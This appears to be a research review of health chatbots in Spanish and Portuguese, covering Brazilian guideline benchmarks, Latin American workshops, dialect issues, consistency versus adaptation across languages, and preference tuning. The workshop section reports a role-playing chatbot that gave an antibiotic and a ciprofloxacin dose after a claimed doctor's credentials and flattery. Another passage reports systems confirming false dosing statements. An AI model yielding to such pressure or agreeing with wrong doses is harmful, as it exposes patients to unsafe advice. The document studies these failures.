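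The Italian and Romanian researchers repeated the cases in their own languages. In 108 comparisons with English, the grade changed only once, when the Italian answer was better. Such close agreement is surprising because ChatGPT's answers usually vary between attempts, and the broad "partly correct" category may have hidden some differences. Still, the study found no sign that asking in the local language moved the advice closer to local practice or further from it.

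An ordinary user would probably get less specific answers than the researchers did, because one of them spent about 12 hours refining the questions until ChatGPT gave precise recommendations instead of general information. The study included no Spanish- or Portuguese-speaking country. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier study in Argentina in which ChatGPT answered 45% of questions about colorectal cancer correctly, but that study used an older model.

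### Brazil's official guidelines

The most thorough test of local knowledge comes from Brazil. For *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected all 178 official clinical guidelines available from the health ministry in March 2026. The guidelines, which managers in the public health system (SUS) must follow, set out how to diagnose, treat and monitor each condition, including doses. Unlike ClinicalBR, this study tests models on how SUS would manage a disease.

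The researchers built two tests in Portuguese. HealthBench-BR has 1,780 statements, half of them true. GPT-5.2 wrote them in pairs from the guidelines, changing one detail in the false version, such as a dose or the time between check-ups. Despite its name, HealthBench-BR is not a translation of HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of open-ended health conversations, which uses scoring criteria written by physicians. The second test, PCDT-QA, is named after the Portuguese abbreviation for the main type of guideline. It has 890 open questions, and GPT-4.1 marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer.

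The scores below, in percentages, cover the half of the guidelines that the researchers set aside for testing.

| | HealthBench-BR | PCDT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Google AI Overview | 70.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 59.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, continued training | 71.1 | 86.3 |
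| Qwen2.5-14B, continued training and reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 85.4 |

Gemini's 79.3% on HealthBench-BR is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. A model that knew the answer to 59% of the statements and guessed the rest would score about the same. The false statements differ from the true ones by a single detail, which makes the test hard, but that detail can be as important as the dose.

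Some systems also judged too many statements true. Gemini judged 63.3% of them true, and Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results, judged 69.6% true. Only half were true, which implies that Gemini accepted about a third of the false statements and AI Overview roughly half. Someone who searches for a wrong dose to check it could easily see it confirmed. Claude and GPT-5.2 did not lean toward agreeing. AI Overview's accuracy score is also slightly inflated, because the researchers left out the 11.7% of statements it didn't answer.

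The rest of the study was an attempt to close the gap by training Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Four other language models first rewrote the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with answers, which turned 5.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) into about 70 million. Qwen was then given further pretraining on this new text. Its score rose by 11.7 points on the true-or-false statements and by 58.4 points on the open questions. When only one model did the rewriting, the score on the open questions was 20 points lower than with all four.

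In the next stage, reinforcement learning, Qwen judged statements from the other half of the guidelines and received a reward for each correct verdict that came with at least 50 words of reasoning. This raised its score on the true-or-false statements by 12.8 points and lowered its score on the open questions by 0.9 points. The continued training had left Qwen judging 58.9% of statements true, and reinforcement learning corrected this side effect, lowering the figure to 53.0%. Without the continued training, reinforcement learning added only 4.8 points to the original model's true-or-false score, presumably because it rewards a model for using knowledge it must already have.

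The trained model beat much larger ones, but its training text included paraphrases and articles based on the guidelines in the test half. It did not include questions and answers about those guidelines. After continued training, the model's average on five other tests fell from 68.8% to 64.1%. The declines included a Brazilian medical exam and a test of how well it follows instructions.

Looking up the guidelines may work better than memorising them. With relevant passages from the 178 documents, the original Qwen model scored up to 90.0% on the true-or-false statements and 86.7% on the open questions, well above the large models answering from memory. AI Overview could also consult web pages, but from anywhere on the web. Searching the right country's documents therefore seems to matter at least as much as being able to search.

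These tests have no English counterpart, so they don't show that models are less accurate on Brazilian guidelines than on American ones. A model might do just as badly on the exact doses in a US guideline. The questions are also closer to what a doctor would look up than to what a patient would ask. All the large models tested now have successors.

### What people in Latin America want from a health chatbot

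Advice can follow a national guideline and still be impossible to act on. Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, explored why in eight workshops with 108 people in May and June 2024. They held six in Peru and Argentina and two with Latin American migrants in London and Cardiff. They mostly kept health and AI professionals in separate groups from residents without special expertise, so that neither would hold back in front of the other. Participants made up stories about health conversations based on simple drawings, so they could use their own experience without revealing it. They then talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which played a character from their story.

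Money was the most prominent obstacle to care in these stories, including the cost of transport and missed work. Others were distance, clinics without doctors or free appointments, and crime. A participant in Lima said that clinics won't see older people who come alone, and that staff ask them, "Don't you have children?" In Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, participants described husbands and in-laws who often don't let women go to the doctor. "See a doctor today" doesn't address the hardest part for these patients, which is being seen without a companion or being allowed to go. "Ask your son to take you today" might work better in Lima, while in Huancayo the person who needs persuading may be a husband or in-law rather than the user.

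Participants wanted a chatbot to tell them where to go and which tests to have. Some suggested offering it through WhatsApp, which works on a slow connection. A group in Córdoba, Argentina, said the chatbot shouldn't diagnose or prescribe, and another participant there warned that diets vary too much between countries for general advice.

The Argentine participants noticed that every answer ended with a suggestion to consult a doctor. But when one professional claimed to be a doctor, the chatbot named an antibiotic after initially refusing to prescribe. After some flattery, it also gave a daily dose of ciprofloxacin for a urinary infection. The chatbot was playing a character, and an ordinary assistant may behave differently.

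The workshops are good evidence of problems that a test written in an office might miss. They can't show how common those problems are, because the researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts or local health workers. Peters and colleagues also didn't measure whether answers adapted to family and cost would lead more people to seek care.

### Differences within Spanish and Portuguese

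Words for symptoms can change meaning between countries. "Estou constipado" means "I have a cold" in Portugal, but a Brazilian is more likely to understand it as "I'm constipated". The Spanish "constipado" similarly means having a cold in Spain but can mean constipated in much of Latin America. The textbook Portuguese word for the calf is "panturrilha", but people also call it the "barriga da perna" (belly of the leg) in Portugal and the "batata da perna" (potato of the leg) in Brazil. If a user reported a swollen "barriga da perna", a model that took "barriga" literally would treat this as a stomach problem and miss a possible clot.

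The evidence on how well chatbots handle such words is mostly anecdotal. In the workshops, Argentine participants found that even GPT-3.5 Turbo responded appropriately to local terms such as "chongueo", for casual sex. A harder example came from an Ecuadorian participant in Cardiff, who said that pharmacies back home had been "vacunadas", literally "vaccinated", and had to explain to the group that criminals had extorted them. The translation errors in the ectopic pregnancy test are a better reason for concern, but they can't show which countries' speakers are worst off.

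A chatbot also has to choose how to address the reader. In Spanish, the "go" in "go to a doctor" can be "acuda" (formal), "acude" (informal) or, in Argentina, "acudí". In most of Brazil, "você" is the normal word for "you", while in Portugal it can sound brusque to a stranger. The wrong choice could make a referral sound cold or foreign, even if the medical advice is correct. It's unclear whether that affects how many people follow the referral.

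The most detailed Portuguese tests, ClinicalBR and HealthBench-BR, are both Brazilian, so European Portuguese is easy to overlook. Good results on these tests would be weak evidence that a chatbot understands a patient in Porto, and no evidence that it knows Portugal's guidelines.

Some people who write to a chatbot in Spanish speak it as a second language. Peru alone has 48 indigenous languages, 44 from the Amazon and four from the Andes. A Quechua speaker may describe pain less precisely in Spanish than in Quechua. In MIRA's English and Chinese questions, vaguer wording led to less complete answers. The same could happen to Quechua speakers writing in Spanish, but the workshops can't show whether it does, because participants had to speak Spanish. A chatbot can also miss health beliefs. A professional in Lima mentioned people who treat a "fright" by passing an egg over the body, and a chatbot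 that took "fright" to mean only a moment of fear would misunderstand what the person thinks is wrong.

Illiteracy can also be a barrier. Huang and colleagues sought out people who help both literate and illiterate Spanish speakers in the United States. Someone who can't read can't use a written answer in any dialect, but might be able to use a spoken one.

### Where companies offer their health features

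Several companies have added health features to their chatbots, mostly for people in the United States. As of December 2026, OpenAI offers Health in ChatGPT only to US users, according to its page *Health in ChatGPT*. The feature can draw on a user's medical records and fitness data. An earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, described a waitlist open to OpenAI's other supported countries, except those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so Spain and Portugal were excluded from the start.

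Microsoft limits the preview of Copilot Health to adult Microsoft 365 subscribers who live in the United States (*About Copilot Health*). It launched the feature in English first and promised more languages and countries later, without giving dates (*Introducing Copilot Health*). In January 2026, Anthropic announced connections between Claude and users' health records for paying subscribers in the United States.

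Google is the exception, offering its Health Coach in Brazil, Mexico, Portugal and Spain as well as the United States, though not in Argentina, Colombia or Angola. When it expanded the coach's preview, Google listed Brazilian Portuguese separately from Portuguese, and Latin American Spanish separately from Spanish. However, the coach requires a subscription and a Fitbit or Pixel Watch. It is designed for fitness, sleep and nutrition, and Google tells users not to rely on it for any medical purpose, so it isn't meant for questions about symptoms such as a swollen calf.

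People elsewhere can still ask ordinary chatbots about their health, as most users presumably do. They mainly miss out on answers based on their own records and the privacy protections attached to those records. OpenAI, for example, encrypts connected health data more heavily than other chats and doesn't use it to train its main models or target advertising. Microsoft keeps Copilot Health conversations separate from other Copilot chats and doesn't train on them. It also prioritises information from credible health organisations, one of the few safeguards on these pages that concern the quality of the advice.

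Anthropic says it designed Claude to include disclaimers, acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals, but its announcement gives no results by language. The triage tests of ChatGPT Health are less relevant to Spanish and Portuguese speakers because the product is not available in Spain, Portugal, Mexico or Brazil.

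## Should the same question get the same answer in every language?

Some parts of a health answer should be the same everywhere, and others should change with the country, but little of the medical content should change with the language alone. Much of the research instead starts from a single rule, either to give the same answer in every language or to adapt the answer to the culture associated with the language. When Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals to choose between these rules, the medical respondents split almost evenly.

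### The case for consistency

Supporters of consistency argue that the same medical question should have the same correct answer in every language, because doctors everywhere draw on the same research. A drug that prevents blood clots, for example, works the same way whether the patient reads Spanish or English. Jin and colleagues treat consistency as a matter of safety, because wrong or incomplete health information "can have life-threatening consequences". A Spanish speaker who asks about a swollen calf is in more danger if only the English answer mentions a clot.

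The other argument for giving the same advice in every language is fairness. Jin and colleagues point out that more than 82% of the world's people do not speak English as a first or second language, so testing safety only in English leaves most people out. Schlicht and colleagues add that online health information is often worse in other languages, and that a model could spread a falsehood in one language but not in another.

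Most multilingual medical tests assume that a question has the same correct answer in every language. Their makers translate the questions and keep the original answer key, which is usually English. *MedExpQA* does the same with an answer key from doctors in Spain. Bui and colleagues found that the usual reason for translating is a shortage of medical test material in other languages, and that few papers defend the assumption. Apollo's developers defend it for their multilingual medical model by calling medical knowledge "language-neutral to a significant extent", though they concede that multilingual training may weaken local detail.

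### The case for adaptation

Supporters of adaptation reply that guidelines differ between countries, and that advice is useless if the reader can't follow it. They also warn that a single standard tends to be the American one.

There is good evidence for that warning. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, wrote 30 cases in which a US medical society and one from elsewhere recommend different scans. For a suspected stroke, for example, US protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones emphasise early MRI. The researchers asked an American, a French and a Chinese model which scan to order. Each followed the US guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. When the questions were in French, the models still followed it in 24 to 26.

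The models correctly applied a named US guideline in 23 to 26 of 30 cases, but a named guideline from elsewhere in only 9 to 11. Attaching the full text raised the second figure to between 24 and 27. Because the researchers chose cases where guidelines conflict, the results show which guidelines the models favor but do not measure how often a French doctor would get unsuitable advice. The results also cover only models from 2024 and early 2025.

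A single standard can also distort the scoring of answers. In *Beyond the Rubric*, S. Dey and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives reproductive health information to women from an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 single-message questions taken from HealthBench. HealthBench's automated grader gave consistently low scores, even to several answers that local healthcare providers had rated highly. The researchers describe seven cases to explain why.

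For a woman in Mumbai, the chatbot Myna Bolo gave more useful answers to two questions than the ones the rubric gave marks for. Asked whether it is legal to breastfeed in public, it correctly said that no Indian law forbids it and suggested a shawl for privacy, but it lost marks for not mentioning legal protection in the United States. Asked about the cost of a contraceptive coil, it said that government hospitals provide one free and gave a pharmacy price in rupees, while the rubric gave marks for details of US insurance and prices in dollars.

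Other cases are less convincing because the advice suited local habits but was still inadequate. Asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo listed suitable Indian fish but didn't name any high-mercury fish to avoid, such as shark or swordfish, which also live in Indian waters. Another woman wrote that she had given birth two weeks earlier, felt depressed, cried every day and couldn't sleep well. The chatbot suggested talking to family, warm turmeric milk, meditation and herbal tea, and professional help if the feelings didn't go away. The rubric rewarded naming antidepressants, and Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs. But the woman needed a prompt referral, which the chatbot didn't give her.

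HealthBench's questions are mostly in English, and Dey and colleagues focused on Myna Bolo's English answers. Their study therefore supports adapting advice to where someone lives, but offers little evidence on adapting it to the language they use. The mismatch arose partly because HealthBench's questions often name no country, while Myna Bolo answers as if every user were in India.

### What professionals prefer

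Bui and colleagues surveyed 170 medical professionals, 121 researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the field that studies how computers handle language) and 57 anthropologists in Germany, Spain and the United States. Respondents read that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages. They then chose between two opinions:

- Language should not influence the answer, which should rest exclusively on current scientific knowledge.
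- Language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own concepts of illness and healing, so the answer should follow the medical practices of the culture the language belongs to.

The researchers also gave the survey to 11 open language models, instructing them to answer as a member of each profession in each country. The table shows how often people and models chose consistency.

| | People | Models in the same role |
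|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 53.7% | 83.6% |
| NLP researchers | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Anthropologists | 19.2% | 16.2% |

At least 75% of anthropologists in every country chose adaptation. Among medical professionals, 35% did so in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States. Only the German result differs significantly from an even split. The 10-point gap between Spain and the United States could easily be due to chance, since only 57 medical professionals responded in Spain and 53 in the United States. The gap between Germany and the United States is statistically significant, and Bui and colleagues suggest that US clinicians may be more aware of cultural differences.

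The models' answers matched those of the anthropologists but greatly overstated support for consistency in the other two groups. With English prompts, the models chose consistency about 96% of the time when playing US medical professionals and 81% when playing German or Spanish ones, the reverse of the human pattern. Developers who want to know what doctors think will therefore have to ask doctors. One model, Aya Expanse, also changed its answer with the prompt language. With no assigned role, it chose adaptation in all 20 English runs and consistency in all 20 Spanish runs.

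The survey question combines several choices. It has no obvious option for someone who wants the same facts in a different tone, or for someone who wants advice to follow the patient's country, whatever language the patient writes in. A US doctor might choose adaptation thinking of how to talk to an immigrant patient, while a Spanish doctor might choose it thinking of Spain's screening programme. The question also doesn't mention hedges, urgency or referrals.

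Respondents could write in another answer, which the researchers assigned to one of the two positions where possible. The most common view in the 44 relevant optional comments was that content should stay the same while communication adapts (13 comments). In another eight, respondents distinguished language from culture. The survey did not include patients, or anyone in Latin America or a Portuguese-speaking country.

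### Language is a poor guide to place

Suppose a healthy 47-year-old from Argentina now lives in Houston and asks a chatbot in Spanish about screening for colorectal cancer. US guidelines recommend starting at 45, and Argentina's at 50. A chatbot that adapts its advice to the language might tell this person to wait three years, but tell a neighbour of the same age who asks in English to book a test. The reasons for adapting are to follow local guidelines and to give advice people can use, and here both call for giving the American recommendation in Spanish. Wong, whose experiment showed how much naming the country can change a model's advice, likewise concludes that language should determine how a model communicates and not what it recommends.

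Spanish is an especially poor guide to a user's country. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, count 20 places where at least a million people speak it natively, including the United States. They asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the national emergency number, without saying which country they meant. In languages other than English, the models gave the US answer about 50% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from overlap between countries' answers. One reply to the Spanish question about the emergency number was "911", which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain. The Spanish answers also fitted Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States disproportionately often, and countries such as Honduras and Bolivia less often. Most of the questions were not about health, but a chatbot could also assume the wrong country when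 answering a patient in Honduras.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answer questions about a culture better when the prompt names it than when the only clue is the prompt's language, but their answers also become more uniform and more stereotyped. For health advice, telling the chatbot where the patient lives is probably safer than naming their culture.

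### Consistent answers can be wrong

The models that Bazerbachi and colleagues tested were fairly consistent between English and French, but only because they gave mostly American advice in both. In the colorectal study by Zeng and colleagues, switching language almost never changed the grade, even though many answers did not fully match local practice. Checking only whether the languages agreed would have missed both problems.

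The English answer is not always the best standard for judging answers in other languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares questions about local culture with general ones across 13 locales and roughly 80 models. Asking in the local language generally gave models better access to local knowledge, but their weaker command of that language often hid the benefit. If the same is true of questions about local health services, a Portuguese answer that differs from the English one could be better.

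Making a model's answers agree across languages can also reduce its local knowledge. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, tested four methods of aligning a model's other languages with one another or with English. On average, the methods raised scores on general knowledge by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but all four lowered scores on local knowledge, one by 3.4 points. For Spanish, the researchers counted only answers that fit Spain as correct, so even this test of local knowledge treated Spanish as the language of a single country.

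### Dividing the answer by content

Both positions are more reasonable when applied to parts of an answer than to the whole. The table extends Bui and colleagues' distinction between how drugs work and what screening guidelines recommend.

| Part of the answer | What it should vary with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How a drug works | Nothing | How an anticoagulant prevents clots |
| Danger signs | Nothing | Sudden breathlessness with a swollen calf |
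| Likely causes | Place and recent travel | Dengue as a cause of fever in Recife |
| Screening schedule | Country | Colorectal screening from 45 or 50 |
| Available medicines | Country | Dipyrone in Brazil but not the United States |
| Where to get care | Country and the patient's means | SNS 24 in Portugal |
| Tone | Language and reader | "Acuda" or "acudí" |
| Degree of doubt | Evidence and likely causes | "It may be a clot" |
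| How soon to get care | Danger, but disputed for minor complaints | "Today" or "if it continues" |

Bui and colleagues found no medical test that separates what should be consistent from what may vary. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) have since partly addressed this gap for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare, using a language model to draft the changes and doctors to review them. Of the adapted set's 1,022 scoring criteria, 335 needed changes specific to Japan, while 471 needed no change or only different wording. The researchers deliberately included conversations likely to need adapting, so these shares don't apply to health questions in general.

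About 84% of the Japan-specific changes were to criteria for accuracy or completeness, and only eight were to criteria for communication. This fits poorly with the most popular comment in the survey, that content should stay fixed while communication adapts. Content may need to change between countries, even if it doesn't need to change between languages.

One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, was about sudden chest pain. In the Japanese version, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. This answer scored 0.51 out of 1 when the criteria were only translated, partly because they still required a Brazilian emergency number. It scored 0.84 with the adapted criteria. The patient needed an ambulance in either country, and only the number differed. But the answer also lost points under the translated criteria for not telling the patient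 to take aspirin, so even first aid for a possible heart attack may not be universal.

### Where hedging and referral fit

A hedge should reflect how uncertain the medical facts are. If a clot is a real possibility, the chatbot should say so in Spanish, Portuguese and English. The uncertainty can differ between Recife and Porto when the likely diseases differ, but it shouldn't change just because the user switches language. The wording is harder to settle, because a chatbot may need stronger words to convey the same doubt if readers of one language tend to ignore mild hedges, as Rathi and colleagues found in Japanese.

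A referral tells someone how soon to get care and where. For dangerous symptoms, the urgency should be the same in every language, but the place should depend on what care is available locally. "Have this examined today" might mean a clinic in Tokyo and an emergency room in Houston. A chatbot can therefore acceptably refer people to the emergency room less often in one country if the alternative is just as quick, but doing so is dangerous if they would have to wait ten days for an appointment.

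The remaining disagreement is about minor complaints. A health service with few free appointments may reasonably ask people with a mild cough to wait longer, and a patient who pays for every visit may want to wait too. But the same reasoning could excuse giving poorer patients worse advice, as the reply to the depressed mother in Mumbai shows. A sensible limit is to let local conditions affect when a chatbot recommends a visit for a minor complaint, as long as it tells people everywhere that danger signs need attention.

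Traditional medicine raises a similar problem. Bui and colleagues cite research that criticises models for defaulting to Western treatments when roughly 80% of people in Africa rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. A chatbot that ignores this may fail to ask what a patient is already taking. But it can discuss a remedy without endorsing it, and whether a herb treats an infection doesn't depend on the patient's culture. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether consistent or adapted answers lead to better patient outcomes.

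## Can training data and preference tuning explain the differences?

Training data probably explains many of the gaps in medical knowledge, especially in small models and on local facts. It explains differences in referrals and urgency less well, because developers shape these behaviours largely through preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. But researchers have mostly tested finished chatbots, so the evidence that preference tuning makes them more or less cautious in Spanish or Portuguese than in English is indirect.

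### How much text there is in each language

Many developers take training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English accounts for 42.1% of its pages and Spanish for 4.4% (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, 2026). Portuguese makes up about 2% of a typical crawl (*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, 2025).

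Estimates of each language's share of the whole web depend heavily on the method. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives English 49.5% of websites and Spanish 6.0%, so English has about eight times the Spanish share. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, from an observatory of languages online, gives English 20.1% of web pages, less than three times the Spanish share.

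A model's training data also depends on what its developer selects. *MrBERT* (2026) does publish the mix for its model, which is multilingual and analyses text but does not chat. The training text came to 6.11 trillion tokens, of which 4.12 trillion were English, 524 billion Spanish and 72 billion Portuguese. The Wikipedia text collected for *XDoGE* (2025) is less lopsided, with four times as many tokens in English as in Spanish and eight times as many as in Portuguese.

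Far more medical research is published in English than in Spanish or Portuguese, although Spanish has more native speakers than English. In December 2023, PubMed, the main index of medical articles, had 31.7 million records in English, 384,183 in Spanish and 117,173 in Portuguese, according to *Medical research production in native languages* (Hamad, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024). The imbalance is much smaller for Chagas disease, which mostly affects Latin America. *Knowledge Production on Congenital Chagas Disease across Time, Borders and Disciplines* covers 876 publications on Chagas disease passed from mother to child, of which 504 are in English, 259 in Spanish and 74 in Portuguese.

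| Share of | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 42.1% | 4.4% | about 2% |
| Web pages (OBDILCI) | 20.1% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| MrBERT's training text | 67.4% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| PubMed records | 86.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Publications on congenital Chagas disease | 57.5% | 29.6% | 8.4% |

Even a small Portuguese share of the training data can be a lot of text. MrBERT's 72 billion Portuguese tokens are more than 13,000 times the length of all 178 official Brazilian treatment guidelines. That is enough to teach a model fluent Portuguese, but it may include very little about any one guideline, so a fluent chatbot can still lack a fact that appears only in Portuguese sources.

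### How knowledge crosses between languages

Models know much more medicine in Portuguese than they could have learned from Portuguese text alone, because knowledge learned in one language is partly available in others. Related languages share many pieces of words, such as "coagula" in "coagulation", "coagulación" and "coagulação". A model also represents text internally as lists of numbers, and training tends to make these lists more similar for sentences with the same meaning. A fact learned from an English article about clots can therefore help the model answer a question in Spanish.

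A model can fail to apply what it learned in one language to a question in another because it doesn't connect the two. Someone in Spain might ask about Nolotil, a common painkiller, while the relevant English articles call the drug metamizole. A model that doesn't link the names could miss the warning about white blood cells even though the warning was in its training data.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, measured failures to transfer knowledge between languages in five models that reason before answering. They asked about obscure local facts, each of which probably appears online in only one or a few languages. Accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question was in the same script as the fact's original language, after allowing for the model, the source of the question and how well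 the model reads the question's language. Once they had also accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages were related or even identical.

This is encouraging for Spanish and Portuguese, which share the Latin alphabet with English. It suggests that a model would lose little in those languages beyond the effect of reading them less well. However, the analysis pooled many languages, the facts were not medical, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. Access to the facts was also poor in general. Even when the scripts matched, Qwen3-235B, one of the larger models, answered only 32.8% of one set of questions correctly.

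To find out why scripts matter, the researchers put the key name from the original question at the start of each model's reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. So part of the problem is linking names, as in the Nolotil example, but most of the gap between scripts remained.

A more controlled experiment found much less transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text from which every mention of certain subjects had been removed. Anything the model knew about those subjects in Persian had to come from English. Under the strictest conditions, only a small fraction of the facts carried over. Most of these were general facts, while facts related to Persian culture transferred at much lower rates. Persian has a different alphabet from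 English and shares little vocabulary with it, so knowledge would probably transfer better from English to Spanish.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, offers mixed evidence on whether models share knowledge across languages. Bandarkar and colleagues cite work suggesting that larger models develop representations that don't depend on language, but also work that found representations specific to one script. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites evidence that models often store a fact separately for each language, even when their answers agree. Separate storage could matter when medical advice changes. A model might learn from recent English articles that US colorectal screening now starts at 45, but still answer "50" in Spanish because its Spanish copy of the fact is older.

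Some facts a model has learned are hard for it to recall in the language of the question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that every model tested recalled facts better when it explored a question in several languages. Adding Spanish or Portuguese training text is therefore not the only possible way to correct wrong answers in those languages.

### What a data explanation predicts

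If a shortage of training text causes the gaps, they should be largest for rare and local facts and smaller for reasoning about information given in the question. The Brazilian case reports partly fit this pattern. Souza and colleagues found a clear English advantage in naming the disease but no general advantage in the other three tasks. Sabiá-4 had the same gap in diagnosis despite extra training on Portuguese text and Brazilian law, but that training would not necessarily have taught it the Portuguese names of rare diseases.

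The better results on tropical cases may not contradict the prediction, because a topic can be local without being rare in English. More than half of the publications on congenital Chagas disease are in English, so a model could learn a great deal about it without any Portuguese text. A better test would use facts that rarely appear in English, such as which patients qualify for a particular drug in Brazil's public health system.

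In the Brazilian guideline study by Abonizio and colleagues, a small model gained 58 points on open questions after more training on text based on the guidelines, so a lack of such text had clearly limited its performance. This is good causal evidence that training data affects local knowledge, but the study didn't compare Portuguese with English.

Spanish and Portuguese seem to be similar enough to English, and to have enough training text, that chatbots are almost as accurate on common facts in those languages as in English. Garg and Fetzer found that accuracy on approved health claims tended to be lower in languages whose grammar was less like that of English, but it was slightly higher in Portuguese than in English.

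Training text can also affect caution directly. If health websites in one country often tell readers to go to the emergency room, and those in another tell them to book an appointment, a model could learn each habit along with the language. Wong's idea that a model infers the country from the language would then also be an explanation based on training data, and it wouldn't require the model to lack any medical knowledge. If it is right, the difference in urgency should exist before preference tuning.

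### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning usually starts with a model that has already learned from sample answers how to reply to questions. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater chooses the better one. For the swollen calf, answer A might explain the possible causes and say to see a doctor today, while answer B only explains the causes. Developers collect many such comparisons from people or other models.

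They then train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*. Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a *d* of 1.39 gives 80%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

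Finally, developers tune the chatbot to write answers with higher scores, while penalising it for moving too far from the starting model. They maximise:

average reward − *β* × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the original model's. The coefficient *β* sets how strongly training penalises this drift. Without the penalty, the model may learn to give odd answers that score well only because the reward model is imperfect. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model and aims for the same balance between fitting preferences and limiting drift.

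For a simple choice between answers with and without a referral, the formula has an exact solution:

odds of a referral after tuning = odds before tuning × *e*^(*d*/*β*)

Here *d* is how much more reward an answer gets for including the referral. A small *β* lets the same preference change behaviour more.

### How uneven preference data could change referral rates

Suppose a starting model includes a referral in 60% of its answers about calf pain in all three languages, so the odds are 1.5. Raters in every language would choose the answer with the referral 80% of the time. The developer has many English pairs but few in Spanish and even fewer in Portuguese. The reward model therefore learns the full preference in English and only a weak version of it in the other two languages. With invented numbers, the result might be:

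| | Preference for referrals that the reward model learned | Referrals before | After, *β* = 1 | After, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 60% | 85.7% | 96.0% |
| Spanish | 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| Portuguese | 55% | 60% | 64.7% | 69.1% |

In English, an 80% preference means that *e*^*d* is 4, so with *β* = 1 the odds rise from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 85.7%. In Spanish, they rise only from 1.5 to 2.25, a probability of 69.2%. The model started with the same odds and the same medical knowledge in each language, and the raters agreed, but tuning produced a gap of 16.5 points between English and Spanish. Weakening the penalty widens the gap to 18.9 points.

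The example assumes that the reward model doesn't fully apply what it learned in English to the other languages. If it did, all three rates would rise to 85.7%, however few Spanish pairs the developer had.

The gap could also be reversed, with Spanish speakers getting more referrals than English speakers. If raters found referrals tedious and chose the answer without one 80% of the time, the referral rate would fall to 27.3% in English but only to 50% in Spanish. We would therefore expect uneven preference data to produce a difference between the languages, but we can't predict its direction without knowing which answers raters preferred.

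### The language of preference data

Developers of leading chatbots rarely publish how much of their preference or safety data is in each language. The closest public figures are for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share datasets. Wilson and colleagues found that English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the volume there and those in Spanish 0.2%, a far wider gap than in Common Crawl. Multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30%, and some of these may also contain Spanish. These figures cover all kinds of datasets, and only about a tenth of the datasets have a language label. The figures make it plausible that preference data is mostly English, but a large company could have its own Spanish and Portuguese data.

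*mR3* (2025) reports that reward models trained only on English data led on an English test of judging answers but fell behind on multilingual ones. Models trained on several languages did well on both. Newer systems have narrowed the gap. The reward model and the LLM judge used for *CroCo* (2026), a method for tuning models on preferences across languages, both beat earlier systems at picking the better answer on a multilingual test.

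A reward model can rank answers correctly in every language and still lead to different referral rates, because tuning also depends on how much higher it scores the better answer. In the example above, the reward model scores the referral higher in all three languages, so its accuracy would be perfect in each, but the referral rates after tuning differ by 21 points between English and Portuguese.

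### How reward models score other languages

The same answer can also get a different score in another language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four reward models and four LLM judges score professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The LLM judges' average scores varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored high, while Spanish, French and Italian scored low. The reward models gave English the lowest average score. Portuguese probably scores near Spanish, since Western European languages clustered at the bottom.

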